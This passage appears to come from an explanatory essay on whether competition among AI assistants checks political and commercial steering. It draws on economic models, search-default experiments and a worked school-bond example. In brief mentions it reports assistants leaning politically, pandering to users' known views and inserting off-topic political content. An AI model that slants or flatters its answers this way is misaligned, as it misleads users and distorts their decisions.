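Users object to sponsored answers. When Zou asked people to choose between hypothetical subscriptions, their choices implied that they would pay about $6.46 a month to avoid such answers. The subscriptions stated whether answers were sponsored, so the figure measures how much people mind commercial steering when they know about it. It may also be too high, because people often overstate what they would pay when no real money is involved.

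### Does the alternative differ?

Switching helps only if the other assistant differs on the point in question. The audits found Grok to the right of its main competitors, and *POW* (2025) reports large differences between providers in the range of political positions their models will express, though most models lean left by default. Someone who dislikes an assistant's politics therefore has some choice.

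Switching assistants makes less difference to many of the other patterns the audits found. Three competing models all recommended Tesla in about nine out of ten answers about electric cars. Dutch voters who switched chatbots would probably still have seen the same two parties come first. ChatGPT and Claude get their basic US voting information from the same organisation.

### Buttons, defaults and habit

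Many people start with whichever assistant is easiest to reach. Srinivasan, then a law student, describes in a blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* how a side button, a long press or a spoken wake word opens a built-in assistant before the user has compared any others. Her examples include Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the version of Apple's Siri that can pass questions to ChatGPT.

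In 2025 a US court restricted Google's use of exclusive default contracts for its search engine, Chrome browser, Google Assistant and Gemini app. This should make it easier for rivals to get onto phones. But a phone can still come with its assistant button set to open one particular assistant, and according to Srinivasan the ruling doesn't address how assistants construct their answers or show their sources.

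The best evidence about defaults comes from search engines. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom mainly used Google. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine and helped them set it up, only 1.2% chose Microsoft's Bing.

The researchers offered another group of Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone. Of those who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later. In a survey of those who had stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy to. The default therefore kept some people on a product they didn't want and introduced others to one they turned out to like.

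Another part of the experiment is closer to steering. The researchers used a browser extension to reverse the order of Bing's ordinary results for some users, which put the most relevant links last. These users noticed the results were worse, but Bing's market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That difference could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

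These people had noticed a problem and had a familiar alternative in Google, yet few left because of it. A provider might likewise be able to make its answers somewhat worse to favour an advertiser or a cause without losing many users. The comparison isn't exact, because a political slant can make people angry while poorly ordered links are only a nuisance, and the experiment did not cover phones.

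Allcott and colleagues estimate that a screen asking Chrome users to pick a search engine would raise Bing's share by 1.3 points. They estimate that Google's share would fall by 15 points if every browser started with Bing and asked people to choose later. Trying a second AI assistant might be even more useful than trying a second search engine, because users could learn whether they like it and also see that its answers differ.

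### Two theories of competition and bias

Long before AI assistants existed, economists disagreed about whether competition reduces bias. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro considered people who want the truth but can't be sure which news sources are good. Such people reasonably trust a source more when it tells them what they already thought likely. Sources therefore have a reason to slant their reports towards their audience's expectations, even if nobody wants slanted news.

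In a simplified version, voters think there is an 80% chance that the school bond will cost each household $100 a year and a 20% chance that it will cost $200. They consider a source equally likely to be good (always right) or poor (guessing at random). If the source says $100, their estimate of the chance that it is good rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.25), or about 62%. If it says $200, their estimate falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.25), or about 29%. A source that knows the cost is $200 would therefore protect its reputation by saying $100.

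But suppose everyone then learns from their tax bills that the cost is $200. A source that said $100 can't be good, and a source that said $200 now has a 67% chance of being good. In this example, honesty is better for a source's reputation if the truth has more than about a one-in-three chance of coming out. An independent rival that reports the facts makes the truth more likely to come out, which is why Gentzkow and Shapiro expect competition to reduce bias.

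Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer were less optimistic about competition in *The Market for News* (2005), because they assumed that people enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Competing newspapers all slant towards a belief that readers share, but when readers disagree, the newspapers divide the audience and slant in opposite directions. A careful person who read both sides could work out what had happened, but most people read the paper they like. In this theory, variety in readers' beliefs improves accuracy more than competition does.

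There is some evidence for each view. Westwood's participants preferred neutral answers, and Conlon and Schwardmann's disliked extra flattery. But *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. Political identity predicted people's choices even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers, and 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before.

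The same paper warns that providers could drive their assistants further apart by training each one on feedback from its own audience. This would happen only if political sorting were strong enough, the training changed more than a few specific answers, and users noticed the resulting differences. A provider could prevent it, for example by weighting feedback from different political groups equally.

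Neither theory of the press quite fits an assistant that can agree with conservatives and liberals in separate conversations. Comparing two such assistants may not help, because if both know the user's politics and pander to them, the user hears the same opinion twice and may take the second answer as independent confirmation.

### Two assistants, one school bond

Whether rival assistants correct one another's lean depends on which way each one leans and who uses it. Suppose the bond would cost each household $100 a year, and each voter supports it if they think the cost is below their personal limit. The limits are spread evenly between $55 and $155. If everyone knew the true cost, 55% would vote for the bond.

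Suppose each voter asks one of two assistants and believes its answer. Among a random group of voters, 45% support the bond if they think it costs $110, and 65% if they think it costs $90.

| The assistants' answers | Who uses which | Votes for the bond |
|---|---|---|
| Both say $100 | Makes no difference | 55% |
| Both say $110 | Makes no difference | 45% |
| One says $110, the other $90 | Half of voters use each, at random | 55% |
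| One says $110, the other $90 | 70% use the one that says $110, at random | 51% |
| One says $110, the other $90 | The more reluctant half use the one that says $110 | 50% |

When both assistants answer $110, voters reject the bond. A careful voter who asks both becomes more confident in the wrong answer, and a suspicious voter who switches assistants gets the same answer again.

When the assistants lean in opposite directions, anyone who asks both finds a $20 gap and has a reason to look up the official figure. Even if nobody compares them, the two errors cancel out in the vote when each assistant has half of the voters, and cancel less fully when one has many more. The 70% in the fourth row is roughly ChatGPT's share of the people in Zou's survey whose main assistant is either ChatGPT or Gemini.

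In the last row, people choose the assistant that suits their existing views. Voters with limits below $105 hear that the bond costs $110, and all vote no. The rest hear that it costs $90, and all vote yes. Five per cent of voters, those with limits between $100 and $105, would have supported the bond if they had known the true cost. This is Mullainathan and Shleifer's divided market, in which opposite slants still exist but each reaches the people least likely to question it.

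*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a more general reason for optimism. It shows that competing providers can serve a user well even if none of them fully shares the user's interests, as long as some mixture of the providers' goals comes close to them. In the bond example, a mixture of $90 and $110 can produce the true figure of $100, but a mixture of $110 and $110 can't. The paper tested the idea with simulated AI personalities and found that the best mixture matched people's views much better than any single personality did. But the theory describes an equilibrium in which the user understands the providers' strategies and responds sensibly, and most people know very little about what their assistant's provider wants.

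*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends this approach to many users with different interests. Its case for personalisation helps balance the worry about pandering, because providers that compete for each person separately have a reason to serve people whom a single standard answer would neglect. This argument too requires the providers' goals, taken together, to cover each user's interests. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise argues that competition is likely to help when models are about equally accurate but lean in different directions. The paper also favours giving users a say in how companies train and evaluate their models, because competing for market share doesn't by itself produce a wide range of views.

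### What competition can and can't check

Competition works best against crude steering. When Grok brought up South African politics in a conversation about baseball, users could see that something was wrong, share a screenshot and get a normal answer from any other assistant. Competition should also work fairly well against a provider that favours an advertiser too obviously. Users say they dislike sponsored answers, and a rival that doesn't sell them, such as Anthropic, has a strong incentive to publicise the problem.

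Competition works badly against a lean that all the leading assistants share. Users may notice such a lean and strongly object to it, as many conservatives do, but they can avoid it only if somebody offers a different product. A new provider could profit by offering one, and Grok's position to the right of its competitors suggests there is some room for this in politics. A company seems less likely to win many customers by mentioning small Dutch parties more often.

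Omissions are also difficult to correct through competition, because a rival that mentions what another assistant left out exposes the omission only to people who ask both.

Personalised answers weaken the check further, because two people who get different answers can't easily tell whether the assistant adapted to them or steered them. Zou notes that an assistant's memory also makes it harder to switch, because a rival has to start without the history, preferences and files the assistant has accumulated.

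Auditors could make competition more effective by comparing assistants, including from accounts with a political history, and publishing the results. A provider that did well would probably advertise the results, and people could act on them without having noticed the differences themselves.
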